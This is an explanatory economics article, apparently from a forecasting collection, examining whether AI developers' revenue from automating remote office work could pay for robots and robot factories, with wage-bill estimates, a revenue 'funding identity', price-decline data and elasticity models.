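# AI revenue from automated cognitive work as a source of money for building robots

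## How automated office work could pay for robots

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Much of what customers buy is help with computer work, such as programming, writing and research. Some forecasters expect AI to take over most computer work while people still do most manual work. The developers would then receive a large part of the money that office workers now earn, and they would have an obvious reason to spend it on robots that can do manual work.

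In its simplest form, the funding claim is that AI automates office work first, its sellers earn very large sums, and they spend the money on robots and the factories that make them. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) describes a similar feedback loop, in which the economy reinvests the output of broad automation in capital goods and chip production. But the passage does not mention robots, and it refers to the output of a whole economy, which is much larger than the earnings of a few AI companies.

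"Office work" and "cognitive work" are loose terms, so forecasters often measure remote work instead. The research group Epoch AI defines it as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. This leaves out some cognitive work, such as an electrician tracing a fault, that can't be done from a laptop. Epoch AI had a language model label every task in a US government database of occupations, and the model classed about 34% of the tasks as remote. But all five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13% of occupations. AI that could do all remote work but no other work would therefore automate some tasks in many jobs but every task in few of them.

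### Why office work would go first

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. Cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, especially in fields such as AI research. Office workers leave records of how they do their jobs in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Tasks done on a computer also avoid physical problems such as objects slipping, jamming or breaking.

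The researcher Carl Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that fast, safe feedback was one reason why programming had gained more from language models than many other fields, while robotics lagged. A model that is learning to program can run its code and find out at once whether it works, and its mistakes do almost no harm, whereas a model that is learning to drive might kill someone.

Copying widens the gap between cognitive and physical automation. Once a developer has a model that can do a job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that factory workers have to make each robot from physical components. Forethought draws the same contrast to explain why physical automation would go more slowly, rather than why it would start later. The slower pace matters for the funding claim because AI revenue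 could grow as fast as software spreads, before there are enough factories to make the robots it is supposed to buy.

Some forecasters doubt that the gap will be long. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks the hardware has long been good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but such machines lacked a cheap and competent operator. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about the hardware in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra leans towards the view that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Lee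 thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because robot hands are clumsy and the machines wear out. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and a fleet of 100 million or more.

If Binder and Cotra are right, developers may have only a short time to earn money from automated office work before robots become useful. If Lee is right, they will have plenty of time, but for much of it the robots they could buy would break too often to be worth having. Even on Binder's view, developers earn revenue from the first tasks they automate, without having to automate every remote job first, and they are earning it now. It therefore seems safe enough to expect at least some years of substantial AI revenue before robots can do most manual work, though nobody knows how many.

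Forecasters care who pays for the early robots because those robots might lead to robots that can build more robots and factories. Forethought calls the accelerating growth in physical production that would follow an "industrial explosion". It expects a preliminary stage in which AI directs human workers through devices such as phones with cameras and microphones, followed by factories that need no human labour, and eventually nanotechnology, meaning production by very small machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that robots able to build robots could double their numbers in one to a few years at first, and faster later on. Outside money matters most before robots can build more robots, because someone has to pay for the first few million.

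### Four sums that are easy to confuse

People arguing about how much money AI will make tend to confuse the value of the work it does, its developers' revenue, their profit, and the money they could spend on robots. These amounts can differ enormously.

The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, has described a quick way to estimate the value of automated work, which is to multiply an occupation's total wages by an assumed 50% gain in productivity and by the share of its tasks that AI can affect. For a hypothetical occupation with $10 billion in wages and 40% of its tasks exposed to AI, the estimate would be $2 billion. Calculations of this kind give about $1 trillion a year for the AI models of 2023, though that estimate came with a warning that it was rough. The figure is the value of time saved, not revenue for AI developers, and employers, workers or their customers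 might keep nearly all of it.

Wages are also an imperfect guide to value. If AI made remote work abundant, the value of the extra work would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as cognitive work, can replace another, such as physical work. Epoch AI gives two historical examples. Farming shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy after machines made it vastly more productive, while the British textile industry grew in importance after power looms and spinning machines did the same for textiles. In Epoch AI's model, automating remote work roughly doubles US output when the elasticity is low (0.5) and multiplies it more than tenfold when the elasticity is high (10). These scenarios cover the whole economy and don't specify who would receive the gain.

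A developer's revenue can be reported as the sales it recorded over a period or as a run rate. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, scales recent sales, usually about a month's worth, up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is well above the revenue it has recorded in any actual year. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $17 billion for the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives $68 billion. But revenue for the first nine months was only $33.3 billion, and if the fourth quarter only matched the third, the total for the year would be about $50 billion.

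Companies also differ in how much of a sale they count as revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. Anthropic's method counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. News outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September 2026, while Mills put it at $50 billion in October. The higher figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's sales would look like under Anthropic's method.

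A company can start losing money even as its revenue grows. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Even a profitable AI developer may have no money to spare for robots. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. The great majority of these are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, and Anthropic would have to meet them before funding any robot programme. A developer's reinvestable surplus is the money it has left to invest after paying for computing, staff and other costs. It could spend that surplus on robots, but it could also spend it on more data centres, which it already knows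 how to make money from.

Erdil estimated how much employers worldwide pay for work that people could do remotely, and assumed that AI would have automated all of it once revenue reached that amount. He then asked when the sales of the chipmaker NVIDIA would reach it. This is a reasonable shortcut for roughly forecasting dates, but the amount would be far too high as a forecast of AI developers' income. Their income would match it only if customers paid as much for AI as they used to pay people and all of that money reached the developers.

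### The funding identity

A single line of multiplication keeps the sums apart:

**F = W × a × p × s × m × r**

F is the money that developers put into robots each year out of what they earn from automated remote work. The other letters stand for the following:

- W is the wage bill of remote work, the total that employers pay each year to the people who do it.
- a is the share of that work, measured by wages, that AI has automated.
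- p is the price customers pay for the AI's work, as a fraction of the wages it replaces.
- s is the share of this spending that reaches AI developers, after cloud providers, software companies and other intermediaries have taken their part.
- m is the share of developers' revenue that remains after their costs.
- r is the share of the remainder that they put into robots and robot factories.

W × a gives the wages of the automated work, a crude measure of its value. Multiplying this by the capture share, p × s, gives the part of that value that developers receive as revenue. Multiplying revenue by m gives the surplus they can reinvest, and multiplying that surplus by r gives the amount spent on robots.

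Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over work that an employer used to pay $100 for. The employer pays $30 for the AI service, of which $20 goes to the developer and $10 to a cloud provider. The developer spends $16 on computing and staff, keeps $4, and invests $1 of that in robots. The capture share is 20%, and 1% of the original wages goes into robots. A forecaster who guesses double the true value for each of the five shares will overstate F by a factor of 32.

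The formula is true by definition, so any disagreement is about the values to put into it. The factors also affect one another. A developer that cuts its price lowers p, but it may win enough new business to raise a. The effect on m depends on how quickly costs fall. For sales through cloud providers, Anthropic counts the provider's cut as a cost, which lowers m, while OpenAI excludes it from revenue, which lowers s. The product s × m is the same either way, as long as both factors are calculated with the same accounting method.

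A footnote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a shorter version of the calculation. He imagines a company that supplies labour at 20% of the human cost and holds 25% of the market, so its revenue would equal 5% of everything now paid for labour. The 20% corresponds to p. The 25% combines a, the share of work AI does, with s, the share of spending that reaches one seller, and these could change for quite different reasons. Amodei also expects cheaper labour to increase demand for it. If W means today's wages, the formula leaves out this extra demand, so revenue from work that nobody would have bought at human prices has to be added separately.

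F also excludes money that developers raise from investors, which could be a large sum. The Straits Times cited media reports that Anthropic aimed to raise around $100 billion from its stock market listing.

Forecasters disagree about the size of these factors, and some doubt that F matters much at all. Some forecasters expect developers to have trillions of dollars to spend, because capturing even a small share of the world's remote wages would bring in an enormous sum. Others expect competition to leave developers little. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion thought that any one model has so little lasting advantage that customers quickly switch to a better one, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Still others think the money will come from elsewhere. Binder expects that "capital would flood in" from investors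 once AI could run the machines, and Shulman expects that a robot could earn back its price within months.

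## The view that AI developers will earn trillions a year

Forecasters who expect AI developers to have trillions of dollars to spend usually start from the total wages for remote work, because developers would need to capture only a small share of them. If employers worldwide pay $20 trillion a year for remote work, one twentieth of that is $1 trillion. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's third-quarter sales and OpenAI's revenue, both annualized, together came to less than $120 billion.

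### Where the $20 trillion comes from

Erdil made the $20 trillion estimate in April 2025. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Pay for these jobs therefore comes to 27.6% of GDP, which he puts at about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplied by four and got about $30 trillion. He then cut this to $20 trillion because such jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

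The US figure is, if anything, a little low, because it implies a GDP of about $27 trillion. With a GDP of $30 trillion, the same percentages would give $8.3 trillion.

The 46% figure is less reliable. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) sorted US occupations using survey answers about working conditions. It ruled out a job if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day or the average worker used email less than once a month. It found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay about 45% more on average than the rest, so they account for 46% of wages.

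But they were asking which jobs could carry on during a pandemic, so their figures may overstate how much work can be automated. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they regard 37% as an upper bound. Even considering only the three most important tasks in each occupation, Epoch AI found that all three could be done remotely in just 18% of occupations. It suspects that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job remotely. For instance, doctors saw patients by video, and the care may have been worse. Replacing the 46% with Epoch AI's 34% would lower the worldwide total to about $15 trillion, though this is a crude substitution because the 34% is a share of tasks, not wages.

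Erdil's cut from $30 trillion to $20 trillion is in the right direction, but its size is his own judgement. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies have a smaller share of jobs that people can do from home. If workers everywhere receive the same 60% of output, Erdil's total implies that about 26% of wages outside the US go to such jobs, compared with 46% inside it. This is believable for a group that includes both Germany and India, but it isn't a measurement. A total of $12 trillion or $25 trillion would be about as easy to defend, and either would be large enough for the argument that follows.

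### What the sellers would receive

Erdil used the whole $20 trillion as the level of revenue at full automation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI companies might keep only about 10% of the value, which would give them about $2 trillion a year.

The 10% is a guess, and Greenblatt treats it as one. In a related estimate for the US economy, he again assumed that AI adds ten dollars of output for every dollar that AI companies earn, but said the ratio might be closer to three or five. Applied to the $20 trillion, those lower ratios would give developers about $4 trillion to $7 trillion.

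Amodei's 2026 essay gives a similar amount, based on a different calculation. In a passage about extreme personal wealth, he imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build applications on AI models earning about $3 trillion a year. That is 5% of $60 trillion, his figure for what the world pays for all labour. The 5% comes from his footnote, where he multiplies a 20% price by a 25% market share.

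| Estimate | Labour counted | Share received | Revenue a year | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil (threshold) | Remote work, $20 trillion | 100% | $20 trillion | The AI industry |
| Greenblatt (guess) | Remote work, $20 trillion | 10% | $2 trillion | AI companies |
| Amodei (illustration) | All work, $60 trillion | 5% | $3 trillion | AI developers, chip makers and perhaps application companies |

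Greenblatt's and Amodei's estimates are close partly by accident. They differ over which workers to count and how much of the money sellers would get. Applying Greenblatt's 10% to Amodei's $60 trillion would give $6 trillion, while applying Amodei's 5% to the remote wage bill would give only $1 trillion. They don't disagree much about how much the world pays its workers, since Erdil's percentages imply a worldwide total of about $64 trillion.

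Counting all labour is a particular problem for the funding claim because the $60 trillion includes the pay of plumbers and warehouse staff, whose work AI can't take over without robots. Revenue from replacing them would arrive too late to buy the first robots. AI sellers could still reach Amodei's quarter of the market, or $15 trillion, without any physical work, but they would have to take over three-quarters of the world's remote work, measured by wages.

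The essay also leaves unclear who would earn the $3 trillion. Its main text lists three kinds of company, while the footnote describes one company with a quarter of the market. If that one company earned $3 trillion, all the sellers together would earn $12 trillion. If the three kinds of company share the $3 trillion, AI developers receive only part of it, and adding up the companies' revenues counts some of the money more than once. Suppose a customer pays an application company $100, the application company pays $60 of that to an AI developer, and the developer spends $30 on chips. The three companies report a total of $190 in revenue, although the customer spent only $100.

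These problems could easily change the estimate by a factor of two or three, but the case for trillions can still hold. If the wage bill is $20 trillion, developers would earn $1 trillion a year by receiving 5% of it. That would happen if AI automated half of all remote work, customers paid 20% of the old wages for it, and half of that spending reached developers. None of these assumptions seems extravagant for AI that can do most office jobs. If developers put $1 of every $20 of revenue into robots, as in the earlier illustration, they would invest $50 billion a year with revenue of $1 trillion, or $100 billion with Greenblatt's $2 trillion.

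Companies seeking investment have presented much larger totals. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki, who argues that if Claude replaces human work from end to end, its market is essentially the labour market for that work. He added that cheaper, specialised models built on open-source systems could make it hard for Anthropic to win a large share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* compares the $30 trillion figure with how Uber counts every car journey as part of its market.

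SpaceX, which also sells AI, estimated its market at $28.5 trillion, and Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI makes up 93% of this. SpaceX's number is similar to Anthropic's but doesn't confirm it, because the two companies counted different things. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the largest part of SpaceX's total, $22.7 trillion for business applications, is based on an estimate of the size of the world's digital economy rather than on wages. Both companies' numbers are also "total addressable markets", which Wang and Seetharaman of Reuters define as the most a company could earn if it won every customer. Like Erdil's $20 trillion, they are not forecasts of revenue.

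### Can revenue exceed the wage bill?

Today's wage bill does not include the extra work employers would buy if AI made work cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has cited the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that using something more efficiently can increase the demand for it.

The size of the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises the amount bought by about 1.5%. If the elasticity stays constant and the price falls to a fraction p of the old one, customers spend:

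**W × p^(1 − elasticity)**

The table applies this to a wage bill of $20 trillion and Amodei's price of 20% of the human cost. The amounts are illustrative and assume that AI can do all remote work.

| Price elasticity of demand | Amount of work bought | Customers' yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as now | $4 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | $9 trillion |
| 1 | 5 times as much | $20 trillion |
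| 1.5 | 11 times as much | $45 trillion |

Spending exceeds the old wage bill whenever the elasticity is above 1, so the wage bill is not a ceiling in principle. The spending in the last row would be hard to reach in practice without a much larger economy, because $45 trillion is about 40% of what the world now produces in a year. Application companies and cloud providers would also take a share of the money before it reached developers.

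A model of the whole economy gives a more worrying result for developers. Epoch AI estimated the effect of automating remote work with a standard formula for output:

**Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work and A is general productivity. Epoch AI set α, the initial weight of remote work, at 34%. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work. Epoch AI calculated only the effect on output, but the formula also gives the total paid for remote work if each unit of work is paid what the last unit of its kind adds to output.

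Suppose that AI multiplies the supply of remote work by 100 and half of the displaced workers move to other jobs, as Epoch AI assumes. With Epoch AI's high elasticity of 10, total payments for remote work rise about 90-fold. With its low elasticity of 0.5, output nearly doubles, but payments for remote work fall by about 96% because remote work becomes so plentiful that it is almost free. The gains then go to whoever supplies what is still scarce, such as physical work. AI could therefore transform the economy while its sellers earned much less than office workers do now. If a shortage of chips limited the increase in remote work to tenfold, payments at the same low elasticity would fall to about a third of their old level.

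Epoch AI thinks the high elasticity is more likely. It cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace one another. Most fell between 1 and 3, and a correction for publication bias suggested a value nearer 4. Epoch AI also points to the pandemic, when US output fell by only about 9% even though roughly a third of workers had moved to remote work. It took the low value of 0.5 from studies of food, which people can't replace with other goods, and regards that value as a pessimistic bound.

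The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because most people who went home kept doing the same jobs. This may show only that much office work never needed an office. Epoch AI acknowledges this and replies that output would grow enormously either way. That is a fair defence of its conclusion about output, but AI developers' revenue could still collapse in a growing economy if remote work can't stand in for physical work. The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers are probably also a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold increase, since no workforce has ever changed that much. Dingel and Neiman, writing for the economists' network CEPR, warned that jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere probably depend on each other in important ways.

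AI could also earn money from work that nobody was hired to do. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave the example of curing diseases. Today's wage bill includes medical researchers' salaries but not the value of cures they haven't found. Amodei left open how the AI company and the drug maker would split that value, and expected patients to gain a great deal. Patel suggested that if established companies were slow to hire an AI developer's "geniuses", the geniuses could start their own companies. The developer would then earn money from medicines or financial services, and existing salaries wouldn't limit what it could charge.

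For work that people already do, though, AI sellers can probably collect less than the wage bill. An employer has no reason to replace a worker with AI at the same price. If a task costs $100 in wages and checking the AI's output costs $30, the employer won't pay more than $70 for the AI and will want to pay much less. The switch itself also costs money. Amodei told Patel that a large company has to put a new tool through security and compliance checks and then work out how to introduce it to thousands of programmers.

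Employers may not save any wages at first. In an example Fortune quotes from Amodei, AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10%, and each of them becomes ten times as productive. The employer still pays everyone's salary, so revenue from the extra output has to cover the cost of the AI. If it doesn't, the employer must either cut staff or do without the AI.

Wages outside the US make up more than half of the $20 trillion, and many of them are low. A model costs about the same to run for a customer in Lagos as for one in New York, so a seller has less room to undercut low wages than high ones. Erdil also expected AI to have a smaller advantage over people on the last tasks it learned to do. In 2025 he estimated that computers were perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at multi-step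 research tasks. Falling AI prices have since made this less of an obstacle, but they also reduce what a developer earns from each task.

### Is $3 trillion too little?

Some people think Amodei's estimate is far too low. His essay describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and one reader objected that $3 trillion was surprisingly little for it to earn. Publicly traded technology companies already had revenue of about $7 trillion when the essay appeared. If the $3 trillion is the revenue of the whole AI sector, the sector would earn less than half as much as those companies. If it is the revenue of one company, that company would have about eight times the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which is huge but hardly a new kind of economy. The reader also placed the geniuses' output between Italy's and France's.

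The essay's own premises strengthen the objection. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working about ten times as fast as a person, so together they would do the work of 500 million such people. Revenue of $3 trillion a year would then come to $6,000 per person-year of work, an extremely low price if customers are using them all. Patel pressed Amodei on a similar point in their interview, putting the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year and saying he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses.

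Amodei replied that customers wouldn't be using them all, at least at first. He expects AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but he thinks trillions in revenue could come a year or two, and conceivably five, after the technical breakthrough. In the slowest scenario he finds plausible, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and reaches the trillions by 2030. On this account, the industry's revenue might pass $3 trillion and keep growing. The $3 trillion figure also leaves out the extra demand he expects from cheaper labour. The passage is about personal fortunes, and a conservative figure was enough to show that they could run into the trillions.

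This answer is reasonable for the early years but much less convincing for the time when such AI is used everywhere. By then, $3 trillion would make sense only if prices had fallen very far or most of the benefit had gone to people other than the sellers. Epoch AI's low-elasticity case shows how both could happen.

The comparison with France and Italy is mistaken because it equates sellers' revenue with the value of everything the AI produces. At Amodei's price of 20% of the human cost, $3 trillion would buy work that would cost $15 trillion if people did it, or about half of US GDP. Customers would save the other $12 trillion, minus the cost of adopting the AI, and could use it to buy robots themselves.

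## The view that competition will leave developers a small share

AI developers may earn little from office work even if AI does most of it worldwide. Competition may push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the models, leaving customers with nearly all the savings. Office work may also lose value if it becomes abundant while there are too few people to do everything else, just as more plans are of no use to a builder who is short of bricklayers. Either effect would lower p in the funding identity (the price of AI work as a fraction of the wages it replaces), and both could happen at once.

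### The price of last year's performance

Epoch AI used five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess to estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. The researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on each test at different dates over three years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

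The rate of decline varies a good deal between tests. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) adds that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Costs also fall fastest when a level of performance is new, which hurts the first developer to reach it. Costs drop by about 66% a quarter at first and by about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something no other model can do, until competition and better technology lower the price.

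Suppose AI does a job for $20 that used to cost $100 in wages. If prices for office work followed the average trend, customers would pay $1.54 for that job a year later and 12 cents a year after that. By then, the developer would have to sell 169 times as much of that work to keep its revenue steady.

Customers don't buy exam scores, though, and many of them don't stay with the same level of performance for two years. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices from across the whole market and 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of the same capability. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (the uncertainty range is about 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last six months of that period.

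*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which is nearer to Epoch AI's figure. It also cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on another.

Epoch AI's and Zhu's results conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers expensive models as well as cheap ones. They also measure different things. A model that needs fewer tokens to answer a question can cost less to use even if the price per token stays the same. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, too few to test the 13-fold figure properly.

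Zhu's paper observes that each new model goes on sale at a price close to that of the models it surpasses, and that the average posted price rose by about 7% a year. A customer who always buys the newest model therefore gets better work for about the same price per token, while one who is content with last year's performance can get it for a small fraction of what it used to cost. Developers' revenue depends heavily on how many customers there are of each kind.

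Falling prices would also do developers less harm if their own costs fell as quickly. Better chips explain only a small part of the drop in prices. Epoch AI (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which would cut costs by a third in a year, whereas a 13-fold fall is a cut of 92%. More efficient models and software presumably account for much of the difference, and developers can pass on those savings without reducing their profit margins. But a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so customers may have been receiving a subsidy. Nobody seems to have worked out how large it is.

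### Models that anyone can run

Price competition is harshest where developers give their models away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run it and sell access. These companies, known as hosts, haven't paid for the training, so they can make money at any price above the cost of running the model, and competition among them pushes the price close to that cost. A developer that keeps its weights secret then has to persuade customers that its model is enough better to justify a higher price.

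Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an article about a September report by the research firm Rhodium, puts the price of a standard task at about $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models. The same task costs about $2 to $4 with the top tier of Anthropic's Claude.

The companies that train the cheap models do the most to hold down prices, but they earn little from those models and can't afford a robot buildout themselves. Companies that host the models usually pay them no licence fee, although Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has been seeking 30% of what cloud providers take in. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had a gross margin of 17.9% in the first half of 2026 and spent two and a half times its revenue on research.

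At the top of the market, the gaps in price and performance are both smaller. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares Moonshot's October model with its American rivals using an overall score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table adds the price of Claude Fable 5.1 from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Input tokens are what the customer sends to the model, and output tokens are what the model generates.

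| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Overall score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | $2 | $10 | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 53 |

No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones. Kimi scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1, at a fifth of the list price. Either Fable's customers were paying for something the score doesn't measure, or they had not yet switched.

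American developers have cut some prices. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reports that on July 30, 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 by 50%. The Stack connects these decisions with companies' fast-rising AI bills and with competition from open-weight models. OpenAI attributed its cuts to efficiency gains, and Anthropic gave no reason.

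According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new models reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so without the reductions it might have risen by about $6 billion.

The $600 million loss is surprisingly small, about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Epoch AI's trend implies that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 47% in an average quarter. If Anthropic had sold the same performance at the market price throughout, it would have needed nearly twice the volume to keep its revenue from falling. The $600 million probably understates the effect of competition, because customers who moved to a rival or to a cheaper Claude model would have reduced revenue without any price cut. Some of the price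 cuts may also have won new business. Still, the figure fits Zhu's description of the market better than it fits the view that prices are simply collapsing.

### Why buyers still pay for the best model

Customers often have good reason to buy the more expensive model. If a programmer's time costs an employer $60 an hour, paying $3 for a task instead of 30 cents is worthwhile if the better model saves three minutes of checking. Price matters more when AI does the same routine task a million times a day and nobody checks each result. A bank sorting its post, for example, would probably choose the cheapest model that is good enough.

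Anthropic has been able to charge a premium so far. Axios reports that Anthropic kept Fable's price unchanged when it released version 5.1, even though the new model was better at coding and multi-step office tasks. According to IT Brief, Anthropic has also moved large customers from a fixed monthly price of $200 or $40 per user to a lower fixed price plus charges based on use. NPI Financial, which advises companies on buying technology, said this would raise total costs for most of these customers. NPI has an interest in warning of higher costs because it is paid to help buyers negotiate, but a seller without pricing power would be unlikely to attempt such a change.

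The revenue figures are stronger evidence. Huxiu puts the combined annualized revenue of the main Chinese model businesses at about $10.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had almost ten times as much, despite charging far more per task. Some of that difference arises because companies that host open-weight models keep the money customers pay to use them, so it exaggerates how much more popular the American models are.

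Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the leading developers' models are also becoming cheaper to run. OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in Epoch AI's example. Lower running costs are a good reason to think that the leading developers can survive a price war, but a weaker reason to expect large profits, because a developer that has to match every price cut passes its savings on to its customers.

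To keep charging a premium, developers also have to keep training better models or offer something else that customers value, such as software that works well with their existing systems. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers can probably go on charging more than it costs to run their models for as long as they stay ahead, but the cost of staying ahead reduces the money left for building robots.

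### When cognitive work loses its value

Even developers with no rivals to worry about could find that the work they sell is worth less than it used to be. Epoch AI's formula in the previous section gave one example, in which payments for remote work fell while the economy grew. A simpler version shows how this happens. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in the economy, P the amount of physical work and Y total output:

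**Y = (0.46·C^ρ + 0.54·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. The weight of 0.46 is Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of US wages that goes to jobs people can do from home. C and P both start at 1, so output is 1 and cognitive work earns 0.46 of it. All amounts below are illustrative.

If a unit of cognitive work earns what one more unit would add to output, its price is the derivative of Y with respect to C. Multiplying that price by C gives the total income from cognitive work:

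**Income from cognitive work = 0.46·C^ρ·Y^(1 − ρ)**

Suppose AI raises C to 10 while P stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. The expression in brackets becomes 0.46/10 + 0.54 = 0.586, so output is 1/0.586, or 1.71. Income from cognitive work is 0.046 × 1.71², which is only 0.13.

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5. The expression in brackets is 0.46 × √10 + 0.54, or about 1.99, and output is the square of that, 3.98. Income from cognitive work is 1.45 × √3.98, or 2.90.

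| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Income from cognitive work | Income from physical work | Price of a unit of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.13 | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.88 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 2.90 | 1.08 | 0.29 |

When the amount of cognitive work sold grows tenfold, its price falls at every elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, the price falls by a little over a third, so income from cognitive work still rises. At 0.5, the price falls by 97% and income drops. Income stays roughly the same at an elasticity of about 0.67, but a hundredfold increase at that elasticity would cut it by about half. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, income from cognitive work eventually shrinks towards nothing as the work becomes more plentiful.

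These incomes cover all cognitive work, whether people or AI do it. If people continue to supply the original unit, AI supplies the other nine and earns 0.12 at the low elasticity or 2.61 at the high one. Developers would have to share the AI income with chip makers, cloud providers and application companies.

The low-elasticity case is a problem for the funding claim because AI developers would have the least to spend on robots when robots would be most valuable. Income from physical work almost triples in this case, from 0.54 to 1.57, although the amount done does not increase, so a robot that could do this work would be extremely valuable.

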